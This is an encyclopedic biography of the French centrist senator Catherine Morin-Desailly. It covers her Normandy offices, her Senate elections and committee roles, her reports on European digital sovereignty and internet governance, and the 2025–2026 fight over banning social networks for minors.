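# Catherine Morin-Desailly: a French centrist senator's career and how she came to digital policy

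## Local offices in Normandy and election to the Senate

Catherine Morin-Desailly, born on 6 July 1960 in Le Petit-Quevilly near Rouen, is a French centrist politician and former English teacher. Since 2004 she has represented Seine-Maritime, a department in Normandy, in the Senate, the upper house of the French Parliament. In her first years there she worked mostly on heritage, schools and the performing arts. She later turned to digital policy, and in 2013 she published a report asking whether the European Union was a "colony of the digital world".

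Morin-Desailly came to data and online platforms through work on municipal culture budgets, copyright and European affairs. By 2017, *Sénat*, a set of profiles of committee chairs from MEDEF, the French employers' federation, was presenting her as a specialist in digital questions.

### Bois-Guillaume, Rouen and the region

Morin-Desailly won her first office in 1995, as deputy mayor for schools and youth in Bois-Guillaume, a suburb of Rouen. She then became deputy mayor for culture in Rouen itself. This order of events comes from Normandie pour la Paix's *Catherine Morin-Desailly*, a speaker's biography for a peace forum in Normandy, and MEDEF's profile gives the same order.

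Morin-Desailly most probably took up her post in Rouen in 2001. That year France held its first nationwide municipal elections since 1995, and by the autumn of 2004 she was already running the city's cultural policy. Some notices wrongly give 2001 as the year she entered the Senate, perhaps through confusion with the Rouen post.

She kept the city post after becoming a senator and still held it in October 2006. It is less clear when she left office in Rouen. OpenSanctions' *Catherine Morin-Desailly*, an entry in a database that aggregates public records, lists a seat on the intercommunal council until 2008 and one on the municipal council from 2008 to 2010, but an aggregator is weak evidence. The municipal dates also cannot cover all her years on the council, because a deputy mayor is always a councillor too. They more likely cover only her service after the 2008 municipal elections.

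She won a seat on the regional council of Haute-Normandie before she entered the Senate. France merged the region with Basse-Normandie in January 2016, and she then sat on the council of the new region, Normandy. She was still a member in May 2021, when she reported a regional allowance of 18,614 euros net a year in a declaration of interests to the HATVP, the authority that oversees transparency in French public life.

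The same declaration lists 35 unpaid positions. Most came with her regional seat: the boards of the Rouen opera, the museum of Impressionism at Giverny, the circus theatre at Elbeuf and two Rouen lycées, and the chair of the regional contemporary art fund. Beyond Normandy, she was president of the French association of orchestras and a vice-president of the Mouvement Européen France, which campaigns for European integration. French law requires her to declare these posts because, besides giving her direct knowledge of how cultural institutions spend public money, they give her an interest in those institutions receiving it.

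### Four elections

French senators are elected indirectly by about 162,000 electors, nearly 95 percent of whom are delegates of municipal councils, according to Alexandre Balossi of the ICP, the Catholic university in Paris. Defenders of the system usually cite Article 24 of the Constitution, under which the Senate represents the country's local authorities, while critics usually complain that the chamber does not represent voters well. Because mayors and councillors decide whether a candidate is elected, years in municipal government are good preparation.

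Morin-Desailly won her Senate seat on 26 September 2004 and kept it in 2014, 2020 and 2026. Senators now serve six-year terms, and half the seats are up for election every three years. Ten years passed between her first two elections because a reform cut terms from nine years to six and rearranged the election calendar.

In 2004 the electors filled 128 of the Senate's then 331 seats. In the first issue of her newsletter, *La lettre de Catherine Morin-Desailly* (2005), she linked the arrival of new senators to the gender parity law and to the lowering of the minimum age for senators from 35 to 30. The number of women in the Senate rose from 34 to 57. Her own victory did not change the party balance, since her party already had a seat in Seine-Maritime.

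Morin-Desailly won her list's last seat in the Senate election of 27 September 2026. Seine-Maritime had six seats to fill and 3,207 electors, and nine lists of eight names competed, according to InfoNormandie's *Sénatoriales en Seine-Maritime*. She stood third on a joint list of the right and centre, behind Agnès Canayer, who sits with the conservative Les Républicains (LR) group, and Pascal Martin of the centre-right party Horizons. InfoNormandie's *Élections sénatoriales : qui sont les neuf élus de Seine-Maritime et de l'Eure ?* reports that the list came first with 1,152 of 3,098 valid votes, or 37 percent, and took three seats.

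Departments of this size allocate their seats by proportional representation, using the highest-average rule. Each list's votes are divided by 1, 2, 3 and so on, and each of the six largest results earns its list one seat.

| List | Votes | Divided by 2 | Divided by 3 | Seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canayer (right and centre) | 1,152 | 576 | 384 | 3 |
| Coriton (Socialist-led) | 726 | 363 | 242 | 1 |
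| Brulin (Communist-led) | 609 | 304.5 | 203 | 1 |
| Rassemblement National | 406 | 203 | 135.3 | 1 |

The six winning figures are 1,152, 726, 609, 576, 406 and 384. The last is for the Canayer list's third seat, which went to Morin-Desailly. The second candidate on Bastien Coriton's list was next, at 363. If 26 electors had switched from Canayer's list to Coriton's, Morin-Desailly would have lost her seat after 22 years.

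### Party and group

French senators usually belong to both a party and a parliamentary group, which need not match. Morin-Desailly has changed party labels several times but stayed in the same group.

Morin-Desailly entered the Senate as a member of the Union pour la démocratie française (UDF), then the main party of the centre. In 2007 its leader, François Bayrou, turned it into the Mouvement démocrate (MoDem). She left the MoDem in late 2008 for the Nouveau Centre, the party of former UDF members who preferred an alliance with the right, and became its spokesperson on culture and the media in 2009. The Nouveau Centre, now Les Centristes, was for some years part of the Union des démocrates et indépendants (UDI), a federation of centrist parties, so biographies often list her as a UDI member. In September 2026 InfoNormandie listed her party as Les Centristes.

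The group is the Union Centriste, which in 2004 was called Union Centriste-UDF and had 33 senators. The conservative UMP, the largest group, had 156, ten short of an absolute majority, and Morin-Desailly emphasized in her newsletter the "central position" this gave the centrists. They did have leverage, but the UMP could also seek its ten votes among the 15 senators of the RDSE, a small group with members from both left and right, and the seven senators who belonged to no group. When the groups published their membership lists in October 2026, the centrists had become the second-largest group in the Senate, after LR (Jacquot, 2026, *Découvrez la nouvelle composition du Sénat, après la formation des groupes politiques*).

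### What a Senate committee can do

Much of what Morin-Desailly has produced takes the form of committee work, and its legal force varies a good deal.

The Senate's seven standing committees examine and amend bills before the whole chamber debates them. If the Senate and the National Assembly, the lower house, disagree on a bill, the government can give the Assembly the last word. Morin-Desailly chose the culture committee when she arrived in the Senate and chaired it from 2014. It deals with education, research, culture, youth, sport and the media.

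The European affairs committee is separate from the standing committees, and its members also sit on one of those. Under Article 88-4 of the Constitution, the government must send Parliament the drafts of European Union laws. The National Assembly has a similar committee. The Assembly's *Bilan d'activité de la commission des affaires européennes* lists that committee's tasks as scrutinising the government's European policy, examining those drafts, checking that the Union is not legislating where member states could act just as well, and proposing European resolutions.

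A European resolution is a formal, non-binding position addressed to the French government or to the Union's institutions. In December 2025, for example, Rapin and Marie (2025) put forward *Proposition de résolution européenne sur le programme de travail de la Commission*, on the European Commission's plans for 2026, in the name of the European affairs committee. The text then went to the standing committee for constitutional law. An information report is weaker still. Senators hear witnesses, write up their findings and make recommendations that nobody has to act on.

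In its 2026 review of its own resolutions, the Senate classed five as having had little or only partial effect so far. In the full version, it concluded that events had gone entirely or very largely its way on most resolutions of 2024–2025. This way of counting is generous. The Senate counts a success when the Commission moves towards its position, as on a minimum age for social media, but other governments were asking for that too, so the move does not prove that the Senate's resolution caused it.

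Morin-Desailly was a vice-president of the European affairs committee from 2011 to 2014, and the Sénat's membership list of 17 January 2026 again gave her that title. Twelve of the committee's 41 members had it, so her work as a rapporteur, the member who prepares a file for the others, is a better guide to her role. Two items on the committee's agenda for 8 July 2026 were under her name and that of Didier Marie, a Socialist from the same department who did not stand again in September. One was a report on the "democracy shield", the European Union's plan against foreign interference and disinformation, and the other was a briefing on the Union's "technological sovereignty" package.

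Public Sénat's *Sénatoriales : un groupe RN, ça change quoi ?* (2026) counted 178 seats at stake in that election, which led the Senate to refill its offices. According to Satellifacts' *Sénat : Pierre-Antoine Levi (UC) succède à Laurent Lafon à la présidence* (2026), the culture committee elected Pierre-Antoine Levi on 7 October to succeed Laurent Lafon as chair. Levi belongs to the Union Centriste, as does Morin-Desailly, who once held the chair. Her vice-presidency dates from before the reshuffle.

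### Rouen's business in Paris

Her first speeches in the Senate drew on her work as deputy mayor for culture in Rouen. In the debate on the culture ministry's 2005 budget, she spoke for the centrist group about historic monuments, some 20 percent of which were in an advanced state of disrepair after several years of falling funding. She welcomed the government's rescue plan, which had redirected 20 million euros to the problem in 2004 and added 13 million for restoration in 2005. She then asked about the works that local authorities had already financed in advance, and how the minister would avoid another freeze. Her own post gave her a stake in the answer, which is normal in the Senate because it represents local authorities. Her newsletter went to the local officials who had just elected her.

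She questioned the education minister about a planned reform that threatened to make economics and social sciences optional in lycées. The minister dropped the provision. This account is her own, and pupils and teachers had also protested against the reform, so her question was at most one of several pressures.

On the front page, Morin-Desailly urged a yes vote in France's referendum of 29 May 2005 on a Constitution for the European Union. She argued that the treaty would give legal force to the Union's charter of fundamental rights, strengthen the European Parliament, set social objectives for the first time and create a European foreign minister. She also argued that France needed a stronger Union in a world dominated by the United States and China. Her weakest point was probably her assurance that the treaty kept public services out of free competition. Many opponents on the left read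 it as a charter for the market, and almost 55 percent of voters rejected it. She returned to the argument about the United States and China in her later writing on technology.

She continued to raise local issues in Parliament. In the autumn of 2019, a fire at the Lubrizol chemical plant sent a cloud of smoke over Rouen and the surrounding countryside. At question time, she told the prime minister, Édouard Philippe, of the population's "anxiety and anger" and called for long-term medical and epidemiological monitoring of everyone in the affected areas, as Ouest-France's *Incendie à Rouen. Catherine Morin-Desailly interpelle Édouard Philippe* (2019) reported.

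She also had a lasting interest in museums. In 2020 she chaired a Senate fact-finding mission on the return of cultural property, and that December the Senate blocked a bill to return 27 objects to Benin and Senegal, in a dispute with the National Assembly. Her 2021 declaration to the HATVP also lists a seat representing the Senate on the national scientific commission for acquisitions and restorations by French museums.

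A copyright bill first took her from culture into software. In 2006 the bill, on authors' rights in the "information society", went to a joint committee, which looks for a common text when the two chambers differ. Morin-Desailly was the UDF's only full member of the committee. In the October 2006 issue of her newsletter, *La lettre du sénateur Catherine Morin-Desailly*, she approved of the exception for teaching and research. She fought the limits on interoperability, meaning a buyer's ability to play a work on any device. She objected to the routine use of digital locks because a person who had bought a song lawfully might find that it would not play on another machine, and developers of free software might be unable to write programs that opened the file. She also opposed the so-called Vivendi amendments because they penalised software publishers to stop illegal downloading.

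Record and film companies replied that copying cost them sales and that they could not stop it without locks or penalties. The bill became law with both. Morin-Desailly thought the penalties would not work, and she regretted that Parliament had left the general rules on interoperability to a new regulatory authority instead of writing them itself.

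## How work on culture and Europe led to digital policy, 2011 to 2015

### From broadcasting to Brussels

After the copyright bill of 2006, Morin-Desailly turned to public television. In the winter of 2008–2009, she and fellow senator Michel Thiollière were the culture committee's rapporteurs on a bill to reorganise the public broadcaster, France Télévisions, and end evening advertising on its channels. She also led a Senate working group on media and new technologies.

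She worried about the internet partly because of its effect on television. France had long given broadcasters free use of scarce frequencies, and in return they had to help pay for production. An online video service needs no frequency, so the state has nothing to offer it in exchange. Morin-Desailly (2013) argued in *L'Union européenne, colonie du monde numérique ?* that this upset the whole system. France's quotas for French-language and European works applied only to French video-on-demand services, and viewers could just as easily use foreign ones.

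She joined the European affairs committee at the end of 2011 and explained why in the introduction to that report. Her years on the culture committee and leading the working group had convinced her that public action on digital matters had to be at least European in scale. She thought the French government still reasoned in purely national terms. It had just announced its own data protection law, although the European Union was already negotiating a regulation that would apply directly in France. The committee then asked her to study how Europe governed the digital sector.

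She does not mention the 2006 copyright bill in that passage, so the link to it is an inference, though her remarks on e-books support it. She complained that readers often could not lend e-books they had bought, and compared this to the digital locks that record companies had put on music, to their own detriment. The link to her cultural posts in Rouen is weaker, since she did not give them as a reason.

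### "A colony of the digital world"

The report's title page is dated 20 March 2013, though some Senate texts of 2026 give another date. Morin-Desailly had spent six months on it and held more than seventy hearings in Paris and Brussels. She heard Google, Amazon and Microsoft, the French telephone operators, tax officials, regulators and the staff of five European commissioners. She told the committee that everyone she had heard had sounded the alarm, but the choice of witnesses makes their agreement less striking. Of the 15 professional bodies on her list, 13 came from culture, the press and video games, and the list includes no consumer association or digital-rights group.

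By "colony" she meant that Europe was becoming dependent on foreign powers and that it was "perhaps not an exaggeration" to say that underdevelopment threatened it. Europeans bought services designed elsewhere and handed over data that others exploited. The European Commission's plan for a digital single market did not reassure her, because nobody seemed to ask whether Europe would be a producer in that market or only a customer. The metaphor is strained because European governments, unlike colonies, wrote their own laws, and most of her proposals relied on their doing so.

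Morin-Desailly cited figures from a European Commission footnote showing that only one of the nine digital application companies in the *Financial Times* list of the world's 500 largest firms was European, and only four of the 54 websites that Europeans visited most. She also pointed to Google's 90 percent share of the search market in the Union and to a study by the economic institute Rexecode, which found that Europe was losing ground to Asia in equipment and to the United States in intermediate services, where profit margins were highest.

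On tax, Morin-Desailly cited an estimate by the Conseil national du numérique, the French government's advisory council on digital matters, that Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon had revenues of 2.5 to 3 billion euros in France and paid an average of 4 million a year in corporation tax. They might have owed about 500 million if the French rules had applied in full. A state can generally tax a foreign company's profits only if the company has a "permanent establishment" there, meaning premises and staff. Google signed its contracts with advertisers through its European head office in Ireland, where the tax rate was 12.5 percent, against 36.1 percent in France. France did lose revenue, but this is a poor example of Europe as a colony, because Ireland is a member state and set its own rate. Morin-Desailly recognised this and wanted the large member states to put pressure on the "complicit"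 ones.

Her strongest argument was about data. It drew on a November 2012 study of American surveillance law and cloud computing by the Institute for Information Law, a Dutch research centre. A 2008 law allowed American agencies to collect data on foreigners outside the United States on a large scale, without suspecting any of them individually. The American constitutional protection against unreasonable searches did not cover European customers of cloud services. Storing the data in Europe did not prevent its collection, because American jurisdiction applied to any provider with an office in the United States, and possibly to any that regularly did business there.

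The cultural evidence was thinner. The president of the French publishers' association had told her that Apple refused to sell a digital *Lucky Luke* album because of the way it drew Black characters, and that Apple's software had censored an innocent word in the title of a children's book. These were anecdotes from an interested party, and she reported them in the conditional. She also wrote, wrongly, that Google's PageRank formula sorted results by advertising criteria, though her next paragraph correctly described a formula that counts citations and a separate auction for advertisements. Her more general worry was that if a few companies control access to books and films online, they can decide what people find, and this does not depend on the Apple anecdotes or the claim about PageRank.

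She made thirty proposals. Some concerned institutions, such as regular meetings of the Union's digital ministers and a European advisory council. Others would have changed the law:

- **Competition.** The Commission should weigh network security, control of data, cultural diversity and European industry alongside the consumer's interest. Services that other businesses could no longer do without should have duties of fairness and non-discrimination, an idea the Union later took up in the Digital Markets Act.
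- **Data.** The Union should forbid companies to hand over Europeans' data at the request of a foreign authority without express authorisation. The GDPR contains a softer version of this rule.
- **Tax.** A European digital tax should help pay for new networks and for cultural production.
- **Public purchasing.** Public bodies should buy more from young European companies, and the Union should demand equal access to foreign public contracts.

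The last six proposals dealt with film, copyright, the press, video games and broadcasters. One asked for a VAT rate on e-books and online newspapers at least as low as the rate on paper. France already applied the lower rate to e-books, and the Commission had decided to take it to court over this. Morin-Desailly argued that the cut would cost almost nothing because the market was still tiny. That was true in 2013, but the cost would rise as the market grew. The Court of Justice ruled against France in 2015, but in 2018 the member states changed the rule to allow the lower rate.

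The committee's debate was friendly, with one real disagreement. André Gattolin, a Green senator, objected that public spending on fast networks would mainly benefit Google, which paid no tax. The chair, Simon Sutour, replied that villages without broadband were losing their businesses. Morin-Desailly sided with Sutour, although Gattolin's point followed naturally from her own report.

Less than three months later, newspapers published documents that Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the American National Security Agency (NSA), had taken from the agency. They revealed PRISM, a programme through which the NSA obtained data from the large internet companies. On 18 September 2013 Morin-Desailly gave the closing speech at a symposium on cyberdefence research. In *La colonisation numérique de l'Europe*, Morin-Desailly (2013) called the revelations only a "half-surprise", because her report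 had already stressed that Europeans were losing control of their data. This is fair with regard to the law, since she had described the legal power to collect data in bulk, but she had not described the programme that used it.

In the speech, Morin-Desailly dropped the question mark from the report's title. She told the audience that colonisation was under way and called for Europe's "digital decolonisation". Most of the speech restated the thirty proposals, but she put more weight on security and added a concern about payment data, which reveal a person's habits in great detail. She wanted the Union to keep trying to build its own payment system.

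### Snowden and the governance of the internet

Morin-Desailly persuaded her group to ask for a Senate inquiry, and the Senate created one on 6 November 2013, with 33 members from across the chamber. Gaëtan Gorce, a Socialist who also sat on the CNIL, the French data protection authority, chaired it, and Morin-Desailly was its rapporteur. Its members held about sixty hearings and travelled to Brussels, Berlin and the United States. The inquiry's report of 8 July 2014 contains 62 proposals.

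The subject was internet governance, meaning the rules and bodies that keep the network running and shape its use. No single authority is in charge, but one of the most important bodies is ICANN, a Californian non-profit company that manages domain names such as ".fr" and ".com". In 2014 the American Department of Commerce supervised this work. In *L'Europe au secours de l'Internet*, a summary of the report, Morin-Desailly (2014) criticised ICANN as opaque, prone to conflicts of interest and answerable only to the American government. Its decisions could also cost European producers money. Winegrowers, for example, feared that anyone would be able to buy an address ending in ".wine" or ".vin" that used the name of their region.

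Before Snowden's disclosures, Washington could present critics of this arrangement as enemies of a free internet, and some of them were. At a conference in Dubai in December 2012, some governments had pushed for more state control, which other countries feared would lead to censorship. Morin-Desailly (2014) argued that the disclosures had destroyed America's moral authority as guardian of the network and made the status quo impossible to maintain. They had also increased the risk that the internet would break up into national or regional blocs. She saw a chance for Europe to mediate between supporters of American control and supporters of control by governments.

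In March 2014 the United States announced that it would give up its supervision of domain names. In April governments, companies and campaigners agreed on a set of principles at the NETmundial conference in São Paulo. The inquiry wanted to put these principles into a treaty open to all states, which internet users might also ratify online. A "World Internet Council" would check that the technical bodies respected them. ICANN would become "WICANN", preferably under Swiss law like the International Committee of the Red Cross. It would have an independent appeals procedure and would separate those who set policy from those who assign names.

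The Senate followed the report with two non-binding resolutions, one on 24 November 2014 on reforming internet governance and one on 30 June 2015 on a European digital strategy. The United States ended its supervision of ICANN in October 2016, but it had announced that step before the Senate's report came out. ICANN remained a Californian company, and no treaty followed.

In June 2014, while the inquiry was still under way, Morin-Desailly and Chantal Jouanno, a centrist senator for Paris, proposed a motion asking France to give Snowden asylum. He had taken refuge in Russia, and he stayed there. None of the inquiry's 62 proposals mentions asylum, so the cross-party group probably would not have adopted the signatories' position.

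However, the inquiry looked at surveillance by European states as well as by the United States. Seven of its proposals concerned intelligence services. The main one was to create an independent authority that would authorise data collection after checking that it was lawful and proportionate. The French intelligence law of July 2015 created a new oversight commission, but gave it only the power to advise the prime minister, who decides.

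The 2014 report went further on industry than its predecessor. Morin-Desailly proposed a European operating system for mobile phones, a security label for cloud services and competition rules that would let "European champions" emerge. In Proposal 43, she also recommended including free software (which anyone may use, study, change and pass on) in public contracts and requiring open standards, provided that public bodies trained people to use them.

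Proposal 42 was to preserve the European principle that software is not patentable. Copyright protects the code a programmer has written, but another programmer may write different code to do the same job. A patent can cover the method itself, so the second programmer may infringe it without copying a line. This is a particular danger for free software, whose developers often have no money for licences or lawsuits. However, the European Patent Convention excludes programs only "as such", and the European Patent Office grants patents on many inventions that use software. Her concern was close to the one she had raised in 2006 about programs that could open a protected music file.

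### The dispute over digital sovereignty

La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights association, argues that ownership is not the main problem. It told a National Assembly inquiry that replacing American or Chinese capital with European capital would leave the harmful model intact. If the harm comes from companies watching people in order to sell advertising, switching to French companies that do the same would do little to protect them.

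Parts of the two reports answer this objection. In 2013 Morin-Desailly declined to propose a property right over personal data, after data protection authorities warned her that it would encourage people to sign their rights away. She called instead for collective legal action against obscure terms of use. The 2014 proposals include products that protect privacy by default and impact studies before companies collect data. Gorce wrote in his foreword that he wanted the web to become an economy of services "rather than a marketing tool".

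In the industrial chapters, however, Morin-Desailly listed Criteo, a French company that targets advertising at individual internet users, among France's areas of excellence, citing a government commission that had praised it as a world champion. Criteo uses the advertising model that La Quadrature objects to. She also wanted to promote big data as an industry, with "reasonable" mechanisms for combining data of commercial value. In 2013 she had reported, without disagreeing, a researcher's complaint that Europeans' attachment to privacy kept them from working on their own data. The reports therefore offer users some protection within the advertising model, but they do not explain why European ownership would make that model less harmful. Foreign surveillance is a better argument for European ownership, because a purely European company is harder for an American agency to compel.

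Another objection is that protection raises costs and slows innovation. Some member states resisted the demand for equal access to public contracts because shutting out foreign bidders could raise the price of public purchases. Joaquín Almunia, then the competition commissioner, ruled out protectionism when several governments asked to match foreign subsidies. Bertrand de La Chapelle, an internet governance specialist who spoke to both inquiries, warned that national clouds would lose much of the benefit of shared infrastructure and could fragment the network.

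Morin-Desailly answered the first point by arguing that access to public contracts was unfair. By her figures, the Union opened 95 percent of its contracts to outsiders, compared with 32 percent in the United States and 28 percent in Japan. She added that supposedly free-market countries used public purchasing to help young companies. Eleven American federal departments, for instance, had to reserve 2.5 percent of their outside research money for small firms. These are reasonable arguments for bargaining over access, but she dismissed the member states' concern without estimating what a European preference would cost.

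By 2014 Morin-Desailly had moved some way towards the critics. She concluded that a fully sovereign cloud, with every chip and program made in Europe, was a tempting but bad idea. INRIA, the French computer science institute, had told the inquiry that it was unrealistic. She reserved such a cloud for the most sensitive data, such as defence, tax and health records, and otherwise preferred a security label that providers of any nationality could earn. The label would keep costs down and competition open, but she acknowledged that American law could still reach data held under it, so it would not solve the problem she had started from.

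She also accepted part of the argument about innovation. She wrote that France had a habit of protecting old business models against new ones. It had clung to the Minitel, its state-run network of home terminals, and had stigmatised peer-to-peer file sharing even though it had pioneering companies in the field. A year earlier she had defended the film industry's subsidies and territorial spending rules against the Commission. The two positions are consistent if film deserves protection for cultural reasons and software does not, but much of what she wanted to protect in 2013 was digital industry.

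## Chairing the culture committee and regulating media and social networks

Morin-Desailly became chair of the culture committee in October 2014, three months after the internet inquiry reported, and held the post for six years. Laurent Lafon, another centrist, succeeded her in October 2020, after that September's Senate election. She has since been an ordinary member of the committee, although English Wikipedia still describes her as chair.

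The chair calls the committee's meetings, presides over its hearings and speaks for it in the chamber. She also sits on the conference of presidents, which sets the Senate's timetable. She can get a subject onto the agenda and keep it there, but she cannot impose a position, because the members vote on every amendment and choose the rapporteurs.

Morin-Desailly used the post to raise digital questions that no bill before the Senate yet covered. Gérard Larcher, the Senate's president, asked her to organise and chair a "Digital Agora" in December 2016, during an international summit on open government in Paris. As Morin-Desailly (2017) recounted in *Bilan de la session 2016*, she argued there that people increasingly had to deal with the state online, even to declare their taxes, so poor connections and a lack of training had become a matter of equality. The Senate passed no laws between March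 and June 2017 because of the national elections, but committee work continued. She chaired an inquiry into the future of the media while another group studied digital training.

### Digital training

The study of training led to an information report written by Morin-Desailly, *Prendre en main notre destin numérique : l'urgence de la formation*, dated 27 June 2018. She argued that children had to learn both to use screens and to do without them. The report was about what citizens knew, whereas her 2013 and 2014 reports had dealt mainly with companies and states.

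The government agreed that schools had to change and acted on both parts of her argument. In 2018 it banned mobile phones in primary and lower secondary schools. From September 2019 it gave every pupil starting the lycée a course in digital science, and it created a recruitment examination for computing teachers. The report contributed little to the new course, because the government was already planning its lycée reform before June 2018.

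A few months after the report, the Senate adopted a bill against the early exposure of children to screens. It would have required device packaging to carry health warnings about children under three, but it never became law. In 2026, Morin-Desailly was still dissatisfied with the education ministry. She wrote that textbooks, homework and marks had moved onto pupils' phones without the ministry working out any doctrine on digital technology in schools.

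### The bill against the manipulation of information

President Emmanuel Macron announced a law against false news in January 2018, and deputies from his party tabled it. In the three months before a national election, a judge would have 48 hours to decide whether to stop the spread of a false story. The procedure would cover only stories spread deliberately, on a massive scale and by artificial means, such as automated accounts. Platforms would also have to disclose who paid them to promote political content.

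The government argued that a false story released just before a vote could do damage that no later trial would repair. Morin-Desailly, the culture committee's rapporteur, replied that a judge could seldom establish the truth in 48 hours and that French press law already punished false news. She also thought the bill missed the main cause, that platforms earned money from whatever held people's attention. Changing that meant reopening the European rules on hosting companies' liability for other people's content.

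The Senate rejected the bill in July 2018 without examining its articles, and again in November. The Assembly then passed it, using its right to the final say. In December the Constitutional Council, which can review laws before they take effect, upheld it on condition that judges act only against manifestly false stories.

The first attempt to use the new procedure, in May 2019, failed. Pierre Ouzoulias, a Communist senator, and the MEP Marie-Pierre Vieu asked a Paris judge to make Twitter remove a message in which the interior minister said that demonstrators had attacked a hospital. The judge refused, finding that the minister had exaggerated a real event. The case supports Morin-Desailly's prediction that the procedure would achieve little, but not the fear that judges would use it to censor political speech. The Senate rejected the whole bill, so it gave up its chance to improve the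 parts on platforms, which were closer to what she wanted.

### Two bills on social networks

France first tried to keep young teenagers off social networks with a July 2023 law. It required platforms to check users' ages and refuse under-15s who did not have a parent's consent. The European Commission objected that this encroached on the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on the duties of online platforms, and France never applied its own law.

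In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines that seemed to leave more room for national rules, describing age checks as appropriate where national law set a minimum age for a platform. Morin-Desailly had tabled a proposal for a European resolution on protecting minors online in June, and she followed it with a bill, which the Senate passed unanimously on 18 December 2025. The bill banned children under 13 from social networks, required a parent's consent between 13 and 16, and provided for training professionals who work with children. The government did not take it up.

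Instead the government backed a bill from Laure Miller, a deputy in Macron's party, Renaissance. Her first draft repeated most of the 2023 law and added a curfew from 10 p.m. to 8 a.m. for users aged 15 to 18. In its *Avis sur une proposition de loi* (January 2026), the Council of State, which advises on draft laws, found that France could not impose new duties on platforms but could forbid minors to use them. It also considered a ban on every network disproportionate, since many posed no demonstrated risk, and objected that the bill gave parents no say.

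The Council of State suggested banning under-15s from a list of harmful networks and letting them use the others with a parent's consent. Miller accepted this in committee, but in the full Assembly she and the government replaced it with a general ban.

The bill then went to the Senate, with Morin-Desailly as rapporteur. In *Rapport fait au nom de la commission de la culture*, Morin-Desailly (2026) warned that the Constitutional Council might strike down the general ban and that another failure would weaken France's influence in Europe. Her committee restored the two categories. The digital minister would draw up the list of banned networks after consulting Arcom, the French media regulator, and could remove networks that improved their safety. The ban would also cover copies of a listed network under another name.

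Her committee deleted an article that would have treated social networks as publishers when they recommended posts to minors, making them fully liable for the content. Morin-Desailly thought the article very probably breached European law, because the Court of Justice of the European Union had not accepted that ranking posts was enough to make a company a publisher. The committee deleted it although the Senate had often called for something similar and she had wanted more liability for platforms since 2018.

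On 20 July 2026 a joint committee of seven deputies and seven senators agreed on a ban covering all networks, without the distinction the Senate had wanted (Mouly, 2026, *Réseaux sociaux*). Morin-Desailly and Miller were the committee's rapporteurs, and their *Rapport fait au nom de la commission mixte paritaire* (Miller and Morin-Desailly, 2026) contains the agreement. Macron wanted the law in force for the new school year. On 21 July the Senate approved the compromise by 243 votes to 2 and the Assembly by 279 to 81 (Loupia, 2026, *Réseaux sociaux interdits aux moins de 15 ans*).

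| Text | Complete ban | Access with a parent's consent |
|---|---|---|
| Morin-Desailly's bill, December 2025 | Under 13 | 13 to 16 |
| Senate committee's version of the Miller bill, March 2026 | Under 15, on listed networks | Under 15, on other networks |
| Final Miller bill, July 2026 | Under 15, with narrow exceptions | None |
| Macron's new version, September 2026 | Under 13, on networks that may harm minors | 13 to 15 |

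### The Constitutional Council's decision

Deputies from the left-wing party La France Insoumise and the Socialist group challenged the ban, and the Constitutional Council (Conseil constitutionnel) struck it down on 14 August. In its *Décision n° 2026-911 DC* (2026), the Council accepted that protecting children from addiction, harassment and pornography could justify restricting their access. But it held that freedom of expression includes the freedom to use online services, and that any limit must be necessary, suitable and proportionate.

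The ban failed partly because it was so broad. It exempted online encyclopaedias, educational directories and sites for sharing free software, but not hobby forums, games with social features or networks that accompanied school activities. The Council of State's opinion had mentioned most of these examples seven months earlier. The ban also applied regardless of a child's maturity or family situation, and parents could not lift it.

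The judges also objected on privacy grounds. A ban on under-15s means that adults have to prove their age too, and Parliament had not specified how they would do so or what limits would apply. The judges struck down only the article containing the ban and did not rule on the rest of the law.

On 7 September Macron asked Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, to move forward with a European text, as Barbarit (2026) reported in *Interdiction des réseaux sociaux aux moins de 15 ans*. A week later he submitted a new French version to the Commission. According to Euractiv's *La France opte pour des restrictions moins strictes sur les réseaux sociaux*, this version targets platforms likely to endanger minors. Warning signs include endless scrolling and recommendations from strangers' accounts. Educational and scientific platforms are exempt, and platforms that follow the European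 guidelines on minors count as "safe by design".

Morin-Desailly complained the same day that "we lost time by not starting from the Senate's text" (Carbonnet, 2026, *Interdiction des réseaux sociaux aux moins de 15 ans*). She had a good case on parental consent, because the new version, like her December bill, sets a minimum age of 13 and lets parents decide for older children.

Her bill would probably not have avoided every problem, though. According to her report, the December text set limits by age and did not separate dangerous networks from harmless ones. Her March version made that distinction, but her summary of it mentions no rules for proving age, so the privacy objection might have defeated it too. The Senate also shares responsibility for the delay, because its negotiators dropped the distinction between networks in July and senators approved the result with only two votes against.

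By early December 2026 France still had no ban in force, and the government was trying to revive one. The Senate's European affairs committee had adopted a proposed resolution from Morin-Desailly and Ouzoulias. According to Bador-Fritche's *Protection des mineurs en ligne* (2026), the two senators want graduated European rules that make platforms responsible for the design of their services, so that protection does not depend on a single age limit. In late October, the Assembly's European affairs committee had unanimously backed a European ban on addictive features, as Satellifacts' *Assemblée nationale* (2026) reported.

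### What remains in dispute

Morin-Desailly argues that a list of networks assessed by the minister gives companies a reason to make their networks safer, and that gradual access protects children better than a general ban that ends abruptly when they turn fifteen. But the list may always be out of date, because teenagers can move to a new network before the minister has assessed it. A single rule is also easier for parents to enforce when none of their child's friends has an account. *France's social media ban on under-15s 'likely ineffective'* (Jones, 2026) cites an expert who said a ban would not address harmful design or the use of data.

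In December 2025 Australia barred under-16s from the main platforms, even with parental consent, which makes it a useful test. If sleep and exposure to harassment improve more there than in countries that rely on safer design, the case for a general ban becomes much stronger. If most young Australians keep their accounts or move to less supervised services, Morin-Desailly's approach looks better. Even with good results abroad, a general ban in France would still have to satisfy the Constitutional Council.

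Supporters of a strict ban point out that some parents have much less time and knowledge than others to supervise their children online. Morin-Desailly accepted this, but replied that excluding parents would leave the platforms unchallenged. Parental consent protects children very little if nearly all parents give it because other parents have. Data on which parents consent, and on how their children then fare, would help settle whether consent works in practice.

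The Constitutional Council objected to a broad ban that also left parents no role, but it did not decide the narrower question of whether Parliament may override parents on a few dangerous networks. Morin-Desailly's March list would have overridden parents on such networks for all under-15s, and the September version does so for under-13s. A ruling on the September version would show how far Parliament may override parents.

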